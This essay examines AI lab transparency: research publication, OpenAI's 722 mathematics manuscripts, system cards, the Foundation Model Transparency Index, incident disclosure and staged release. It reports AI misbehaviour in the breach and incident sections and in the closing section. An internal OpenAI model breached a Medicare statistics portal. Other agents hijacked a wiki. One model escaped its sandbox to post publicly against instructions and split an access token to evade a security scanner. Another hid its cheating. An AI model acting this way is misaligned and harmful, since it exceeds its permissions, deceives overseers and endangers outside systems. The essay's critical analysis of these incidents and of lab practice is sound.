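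OpenAI faced a different complaint in December 2025, when *Wired* reported that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was drifting from real research towards advocacy for its employer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that as a leading AI developer it had to work on solutions as well as publish research on problems. A spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous and pointed out that OpenAI had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its research.

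Both articles relied heavily on unnamed insiders, and researchers may overestimate the quality of their own rejected papers. Still, fear of misuse doesn't easily explain the complaint about economics, because a criminal gains almost nothing from an estimate of job losses.

Labs also have selfish reasons to publish. Bostrom notes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputations, and that publishing lets a company measure its work against outside standards and gain prestige. These reasons apply most strongly to impressive results, and much less to a study showing that a lab's product misleads people.

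### Counting the papers

Two studies have tried to find out what labs publish. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected every paper relevant to safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and sorted them into nine approaches. They also considered how much incentive the companies had to pursue each approach, since a lab may do research it doesn't publish.

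They named three neglected areas where they did not expect incentives to improve much. One was model organisms of misalignment, in which researchers deliberately create a badly behaved model to study it. Another was multi-agent safety, which deals with what happens when AI systems interact. The last was safety by design, which includes attempts to prove formally that a system will behave in a certain way.

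Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a larger sample and a broader definition. From 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, they picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability, about one in eight. They compared the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended, and paid less attention over time to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

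Neither study can show how much research the labs finished and then withheld. A shortage of papers on addictive chatbots could mean that a company suppressed its findings or that it never studied the problem. Paper counts also give a major discovery and a minor technical note equal weight. But the gap that Strauss and colleagues describe is particularly hard for outside researchers to fill, because they would usually need the companies' records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outsiders more access to such data, which would do more for transparency than another paper on training methods.

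### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that nobody outside the company could use. The release is a good test of how useful publication is when readers can't repeat the work.

It followed a dispute over OpenAI's announcement in September that the model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising the company for rushing the announcement without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI then helped set up an independent panel of mathematicians. The panel urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and avoid turning them into marketing, according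 to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

OpenAI followed some of this advice. It put the manuscripts in a public repository, grouped them into 372 families of related results, and promised to record corrections. It also gave the average amount of computing used per result, equivalent to about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company added shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, it did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. It also did not name the model.

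Mathematics suits this sort of release best because readers can check a proof without knowing how anyone came up with it. OpenAI made checking easier by translating many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42 per cent of the main results were translated, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Readers had to find the mistakes in the rest themselves or wait for OpenAI to find them.

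Some errors turned up within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

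People still need to read proofs that a computer has checked. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier-Stokes proof didn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The result may well be correct, but someone who studies the paper may not be studying the proof that the computer checked.

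The amount of material was also a problem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean check, Infobae reports. Another mathematician called some of the manuscripts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Others were thrilled. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the release began a new era for mathematics, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would deserve an instant Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

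Outsiders can eventually check whether the proofs are right, but not what OpenAI says about the model. The company told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant, after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model's success rate can't be worked out by dividing the 372 families by 4,000, which gives 9 per cent, because a family may contain several results and the company may have left out correct but dull ones. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to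 solve as well. That would help other scientists judge what such a model is good for, and at worst it would cause OpenAI some embarrassment.

Earlier claims about AI and mathematics show how much the supporting material matters. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, knew them well enough to reply right away that the model had only found existing papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Three months earlier, OpenAI had said that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three former medallists graded the proofs, but The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle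 even longer* notes that the company did not disclose the model's design or the cost per problem, so critics could assess only the answers.

In 2026, Meta made a claim that was easier to check when it said its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the mathematicians had used an ordinary chat window, so others could try the same thing. They might not get the same answers, since a chatbot's output varies and companies update their models, but they wouldn't have to rely entirely on Meta's word.

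### Misuse or commercial secrecy

The two reasons labs give for secrecy, misuse and competition, often apply together. Bostrom's argument also justifies trade secrets in the public interest, since a lab that keeps its lead has more room to slow down for safety. That justification applies to capability research, but not to a safety technique that other labs could use or a study of how chatbots affect their users.

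To judge why a lab withheld information, an outsider can start by considering who could use it. Only a rich competitor or a government could use the details of how OpenAI trained GPT-4, while far more people could use an attack recipe. If a lab publishes the recipe but withholds the training details, misuse is probably not its main concern.

How long a lab delays publication can also suggest its motive. A lab that fears misuse should wait until defenders have a fix, which may take a week or may never happen, whereas a commercial secret loses its value when competitors catch up. The standard six-month delay reported for "strategic" papers at Google DeepMind fits the commercial explanation better, because no one can know in advance that every danger will take six months to fix.

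If a lab publishes its successes but withholds studies in which its model does worse than a rival's, it is more likely protecting its reputation than preventing misuse. Outsiders rarely know about withheld studies, so they depend on former employees to reveal them. A lab could remove some of the doubt about its motives by listing the projects it has decided not to publish, with a general reason for each.

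In the case of the manuscripts, the risk of misuse may well explain why OpenAI hasn't released the model. A system that can do research mathematics can probably do other difficult things, and the company says it is working to release it responsibly. But that risk doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the model's name, and it is a weak reason to withhold the list of problems the model failed to solve. Competition is a likelier reason. OpenAI says it set the model to work on the most famous problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing power, only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one of them.

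A lab may also hold a result back because it might be wrong. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem in the mathematics of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Mathematicians complained about the secrecy, although some had complained earlier that OpenAI published too much before checking it. Alex Townsend of Cornell University had suggested that the company announce the computer-checked manuscripts first, which would have let readers start with proofs they didn't have to take on trust.

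## System cards, risk reports and incident disclosures

Most of what labs publish about their own products is harder to check than a proof written by a model, because it describes tests or events that readers can't observe. Labs publish this information in several kinds of document, which are easy to confuse with one another and with ordinary research papers.

| Document | What it covers | When it appears | What a reader needs to check it |
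|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A method or finding that others can reuse | When the lab chooses | The method, the data and often a lot of computing power |
| Safety framework | The lab's standing rules on which dangers to test for and how to respond | Before the models it governs, with later revisions | The lab's later behaviour |
| System card | One model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards | Normally at release | The model, the test questions and the settings |
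| Risk report | The overall level of risk from the lab's models | Periodically | The evidence for each step of the argument, much of it internal |
| Incident report | One event, such as a model breaking into a website | After the event, sometimes long after | The lab's logs and the victim's records |

Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also publish an account of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic published this account for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's *System Card* (2026).

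### What a reader can check in the Mythos Preview card

The 244-page card, dated 7 April 2026, was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it did not make generally available. The company gave the model only to partners that maintain important software, for use in cybersecurity. It says the framework did not require this restriction.

Going by the table of contents, about 90 of those pages cover alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Another 39 cover the model's welfare, including a 20-hour assessment by a clinical psychiatrist, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). Only seven cover hacking, the main reason Anthropic withheld the model, though the company also published a separate technical post on the subject.

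Outsiders can check a few of the card's claims. Anthropic says its web crawler, ClaudeBot, follows site owners' instructions about what crawlers may collect, and site owners can check their server logs for violations. Readers can also confirm that the card contains the risk discussion the framework requires.

Anthropic reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Software developers who receive the details of a flaw can check that it is real by reproducing it, but they can't tell from the flaw how many attempts the model needed or whether anyone helped it.

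Test scores are harder to check. According to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), Mythos Preview beat the best publicly reported competitor in 17 of the 18 comparisons Anthropic published, by a median of 13.1 points in those 17. The magazine notes that Anthropic produced all the figures and that nobody had independently verified them.

Even partners with access to the model can't fully check its scores. A model can score too high on a test because it saw the questions during training, and Anthropic discusses this problem in the card for several tests. To check that discussion, an outsider would need the training data, which Anthropic describes only as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

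Notes to a table can also change what a score means. In a results table for a later model, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that the labs' scores on one hacking test come from different tasks. A reader who skipped the note would wrongly assume that the models had all attempted the same tasks.

Readers mostly have to take Anthropic's word for claims about its internal work. One danger the framework covers is AI that speeds up AI research so much that two years of progress happen in one. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than expected from the previous trend, but attributes the extra improvement to other causes. It says it is less confident of this conclusion than it was for any earlier model. An outsider would need to know how the company's researchers had worked over the preceding months to judge Anthropic's explanation.

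A passage from the card, reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, also describes rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so. Anthropic still calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure. Both statements could be true, because a more capable model can misbehave less often but do more damage when it does. Anthropic's admissions are probably more trustworthy than its praise because a company has less reason to invent them, although they also suggest that the model is powerful.

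Outside testers, including government organisations, also examined Mythos Preview. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary of findings by one of them, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. It also removed a quotation from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. Someone with Eleos's report could have found the first mistake by comparing the two documents, but would have needed Anthropic's records to find the second.

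The card's timing limits its value as a warning. Anthropic made an early version of the model available for internal use on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour, and published the card six weeks later. Until then, outsiders could not use the card to judge the risks of internal deployment.

### Models released without cards

In 2025 some labs released models without first publishing system cards. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published a model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

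Outsiders could prompt these models themselves, but they could not see how the models behaved without safeguards or find out whether the labs had tested that. When a lab publishes a system card late, people are already relying on the model, so the lab has a strong reason to play down any finding that might force it to withdraw the model.

OpenAI's reason for omitting a card is sensible in principle, since a long report on every minor update would waste time. But the company decides which of its models count as frontier models. A page listing the tests it had run and explaining why an earlier card still applied would have taken little work and given readers specific claims to dispute.

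### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more than system cards, but publishing test results late can lower a company's score. Two of its indicators, on capability tests and risk tests, depend on whether the developer published the results at the same time as it released the model.

The index has 100 indicators, each a question with notes on what counts as an adequate answer. A company gets a point for each one it satisfies. One indicator requires a company to name its five largest sources of licensed training data. OpenAI disclosed nothing on this and scored zero on that indicator, according to the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM).

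| Area | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | 34 | Data sources, pay of data workers, computing power, energy use |
| The model itself | 30 | Design, test results, outside testers, safeguards |
| Use and effects | 36 | Number of users, misuse reports, protection for whistleblowers |

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the third edition. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, partly because it disclosed six things that no other company did. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78. A middle group of seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15, with Midjourney and xAI tied for last at 14.

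The middle group includes all five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. That is plausible, but the scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better than those that let the researchers prepare them.

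The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers compiled reports for six companies themselves, including Anthropic, using an AI agent to help find information they might have missed.

This makes the fall in the average score, from 58 to about 41, even harder to interpret. In 2024 companies published new information in their reports on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so scores would probably have dropped once fewer companies took part. Some of the rewritten indicators are also stricter, so a company could lose points while disclosing as much as before.

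The four companies added in 2025 scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, which also lowered the average. The other nine averaged about 49, so the new companies account for roughly half of the fall. This comparison is rough, because the 2024 average included five companies that the 2025 average leaves out.

Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs, which finished among the top three, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Lower participation also can't explain the large falls at Meta and OpenAI, since both submitted their own reports.

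The index also cannot cover every release. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the model scored for xAI, so the late card for Grok 4 did not affect the company's result.

The researchers score whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true. A company can earn a point for publishing its energy use even if the figure is wrong, because outsiders cannot check it. A lab that describes weak safeguards can outscore one that has strong safeguards and says nothing about them. Since every indicator counts equally, a company gains as much by publishing its water use as by stating what level of risk it considers unacceptable.

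### When a lab should leave things out

A higher score isn't always better for the public either, because some of what a lab could disclose would help attackers. If a lab finds that its model can help an amateur make a pathogen, a government body that has the full account can ask specialists how serious the problem is, request further tests, and warn other labs whose models may have the same ability. The public needs to know only that the lab found a serious danger, how it responded and who checked the work.

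Labs have a much weaker case for redacting their overall conclusion, their confidence in it, or the fact that a safeguard failed than for redacting technical details. A redacted risk report is most useful when the lab marks and explains each redaction and says whether an outsider has read the missing text.

The need for secrecy can also be temporary. If a lab redacts a passage because it describes a flaw, it can restore the passage after fixing the flaw, and readers can then judge whether the redaction was justified. This works less well for a biological danger, which may have no fix.

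### The Medicare breach

When an AI agent breaks into someone else's computer system, the lab has to decide when to tell the owner and when to tell the public. The owner usually needs to know at once, but publishing the details that early could help other attackers use the same weakness.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model, which lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products, was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server, according to OpenAI's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian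 breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Most of the dates below come from those documents, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The model enters the portal | 0 |
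| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 101 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after its agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. It attributed its delay in reporting the breach to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and OpenAI's decision to email a public mailbox.

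The need to investigate is a weak excuse for not telling the portal's owner. OpenAI knew for about four weeks that a government server had a hole other attackers might also find. Services Australia then needed only five days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. If OpenAI had sent even a rough warning in mid-August, the agency could have closed the hole weeks earlier.

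OpenAI made an important mistake even after an investigation. Its email said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later public account listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Before that account came out, officials had repeated the original assurance in a briefing for the responsible minister. First reports of an incident are often wrong, which is a good reason to label them provisional and correct them quickly.

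The agency was also responsible for some of the delay. The email sat in its mailbox for almost 36 hours before anyone noticed it, and another week passed before the prime minister's office heard about the breach. Staff initially rated the breach's impact as low. The agency's head of information security also wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. A victim may have good security reasons to keep a breach quiet, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment, so the public can't always rely on the victim to disclose it.

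OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology in person at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information.

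Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting it. Kwon's answer suggests that outsiders would know little about such incidents if labs did not look for them and report them.

### Which incidents become public

OpenAI had already faced complaints for deciding not to disclose an incident. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring and that company officials had known about it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents,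 including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public.

The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that such reports go to the authorities, not the public, under the EU's code of practice for AI companies.

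OpenAI set out its own rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a possible incident. Investigators then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. More complex cases have no deadline, even though they include those in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company and delay could do the most harm.

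OpenAI published six reports along with the framework. In one case, an unreleased model wrote instructions telling an agent to disregard OpenAI's rules and hide its cheating. The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. Two days after the reports were published, an employee in the Australian minister's office read about the new deadlines in the news and asked whether they applied to the breach.

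OpenAI warned that the six reports do not show how often its models misbehave. To estimate that, readers would need to know how many runs the company examined, how it chose them and how many incidents it found. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing tests run since November 2025 and had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents. It says the review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

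A lab that searches this hard will probably find more incidents than one that barely looks, so a simple count could make the more careful lab look more dangerous. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. That statement is more reassuring if Anthropic had searched thoroughly.

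## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a lab reviews each step before taking the next. This is meant to reveal dangers earlier, while the lab can still change its plans, whereas labs use system cards and incident reports to tell outsiders about dangers they have already found.

Staged release is easy to confuse with other ways labs can be cautious. A lab that delays a model, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022, later releases it all at once, so outsiders learn nothing from the model in the meantime. A lab that withholds a model has no plan to release it. Restricted access limits who can use a model, perhaps permanently. A restriction counts as a stage only if the lab reviews what the first users do and is prepared to widen access afterwards.

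### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels, from closed to open, drawing on five years of publicly known systems.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing to use, and perhaps no news that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | More over time, with research and monitoring between steps | GPT-2 |
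| Hosted | A website or app for putting in prompts and reading the results | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything used to make them | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

The more open a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study it, but the harder it is for the developer to control misuse. Staged release is perhaps better understood as a route between levels of access than as one of the levels on the list, because it describes how access changes over time, while the others describe access at one moment. GPT-2, for example, started as a staged release and can now be downloaded.

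A developer can make a model available to download that most people still can't use. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a developer makes available from what people can use, which also depends on money, software and how well the model suits their needs. For example, anyone could download the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, but running even a compressed copy took at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 in total, excluding servers.

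An easy interface can widen access to a model even when the lab has released nothing new. After OpenAI published the second-smallest version of GPT-2, Adam King launched a website where anyone could try the released versions without writing code, according to OpenAI. A lab that plans its stages only around the files it publishes can overlook this kind of jump in users.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, often for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four versions of different sizes, measured by their number of parameters, or weights. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse, so it released the smallest version first and held back the others.

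| Month in 2019 | Version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

The full version came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The updated report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), sets out what OpenAI and four partner organisations had learned during the nine months. The partners studied the larger versions before their public release. In return, they sent OpenAI an update every four weeks and showed it their manuscripts 30 days before submitting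 them. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested how credible people found the text. For an early survey, they hand-picked the most readable articles. About 66 per cent of readers found the articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75 per cent, statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles.

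Hand-picking shows a model at its best, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without it, using software only to remove stray material such as advertisements. For each of the three larger versions, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought the author wasn't human. The model wrote every story from the first sentence of the same news article about a North Korean ship, so the results may not hold for other subjects.

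OpenAI gave the small difference between the top two scores as one reason to release the full version. The full version scored 0.19 points above the previous version, which was already public, but 0.84 points above the one released in May. A weakness of this reasoning is that, by comparing each stage only with the one before, a lab could gradually end up releasing a model it would have refused to release all at once.

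Machine text got harder to detect as the models grew. OpenAI's simple detector, tested on equal amounts of human and machine text, was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest version and 74 per cent for the largest. The stronger detector released in November reached about 95 per cent for the largest, but OpenAI had written in August that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate.

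If machine-written posts are rare, a detector that judges 95 per cent of both human and machine posts correctly can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 posts on a website are machine-written. The detector catches 95 of them but also flags 4,995 posts written by people, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged posts are synthetic. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, half of the flagged posts are synthetic.

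OpenAI also looked for misuse by watching public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but most showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI saw no sign that they were writing code to do it. OpenAI couldn't learn from these forums what criminals or governments did in private, but it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

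Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They fine-tuned copies of it on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts, and the copies produced propaganda largely consistent with each ideology. So the lack of visible misuse was probably due more to the people on the forums than to the model's limits.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, announced a copy of the full version and published its weights. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reported results similar to the original's on most datasets. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, the fake-news generator from the University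 of Washington, and argued that releasing their model would help people build defences.

Not everyone who could replicate the model published it. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to release his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The work was also tedious, which delays a determined group but does not stop it. In his account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy complains about badly documented software and problems that he could solve only by trial and error.

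### Four premises behind staging

Staged release reduces harm only if an early stage teaches the developer something about the next one, others can't catch up in the meantime, defenders use the time to prepare, and the developer would stop the release if the results were bad. The evidence from GPT-2's staged release is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

In the early stages, OpenAI saw programmers use GPT-2 to complete code and writers use it to draft text, and it saw no wave of spam. But its best evidence about the full version came from tests of that version. Kreps and McCain needed only stories from the unreleased model, which OpenAI could generate for them without publishing anything. The absence of misuse of a weak model is also only limited evidence that a stronger one is safe, because some misuse becomes worthwhile only when the text is reliable enough to need no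 editing. OpenAI thought that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent.

The assumption that others couldn't catch up proved the weakest. Solaiman and colleagues accepted in November that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could reproduce the results. Other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI said it was continuing with its schedule so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

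Defenders used the time at least for research. In May, OpenAI published sample texts from all four versions, which let people study the largest model's output without being able to run it. Other groups also built detectors, and one tool that highlights suspicious words helped raise untrained readers' accuracy at spotting generated text from 54 to 72 per cent. But none of this was a reliable defence, and OpenAI expected websites to keep relying heavily on the clues they already used against spam written by people, such as how quickly an account posts or how many accounts share an internet address.

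It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have stopped, or how close it came, because it never specified what evidence would make it stop. In August it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan. By November it knew that extremists could adapt the model and that detectors weren't good enough to use alone. But it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it knew that a similar model was already public. Releasing the full version was a reasonable decision on that evidence.

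### How long the useful window lasts

The useful window is the period in which holding a model back still gives defenders an advantage. It ends as soon as other people can get the model or an equivalent, however that happens:

useful window = the shortest of the times to replication, leak and general release

GPT-2 was replicated about six months after OpenAI announced it in February, and general release came about three months after that. No leak of the larger versions is known. Staged release therefore delayed wider access to a comparable model by about six months, and OpenAI's last three months of caution added very little to that delay.

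Six months may overstate the window, because it counts only up to the first public copy, and a group that wanted to misuse the model would have had no reason to announce its own. The window for the final stage lasted a few weeks at most. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November, but the students' copy of the full model also appeared in August.

Leaks can end a window much faster. In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online. The leak alone ended the window, since Meta had planned no general release and nobody had needed to replicate the models. In a paper that month, Solaiman had warned that restricting who may download a model is unreliable, because a developer can't fully monitor whether approved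 users pass the files on. Stability AI had earlier let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

A lab can delay a leak of a model's weights by keeping them on its own servers, though it then has to protect them from theft. It has little control over how soon others replicate the model, which now depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

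How long the window should be depends on what defenders have to do in it. If users need two months to patch the software flaws a model can find, a one-month window leaves many of them exposed. Nine months was not enough to build a reliable detector of synthetic text, so even OpenAI's full schedule would have been too short for that purpose.

### The stage outsiders don't see

Employees usually work with a model before any customer does. The model is still fully closed to the public at this point, but its release has already begun inside the company, where the model sometimes has access to real computer systems.

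METR argued in 2025 that tests before public release come too late for some of the most serious dangers. Such tests make sense for cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still in the lab. Thieves may steal its weights, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals its developers never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to other computers. Pausing internal use removes some of these risks, but someone can still steal the weights.

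METR still considers tests before release necessary, but it also wants labs to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecast what future models will be able to do, and publish their policies for handling the risks. It accepts that keeping a model's existence secret provides some security, and losing that security is a real drawback of its proposal. Most of METR's examples were hypothetical when it made the argument, but the 2026 Medicare breach, which involved an experimental internal model, made the argument much more believable.

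OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes in some detail an internal deployment in which the company gave some employees a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model had earlier disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but it also turned out to be persistent in unwanted ways.

In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep it offline. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its entry.

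In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after spotting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised both halves and rejoined them when it needed the token. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step could have looked harmless on its own, so a safeguard that judges one action at a time could miss the plan.

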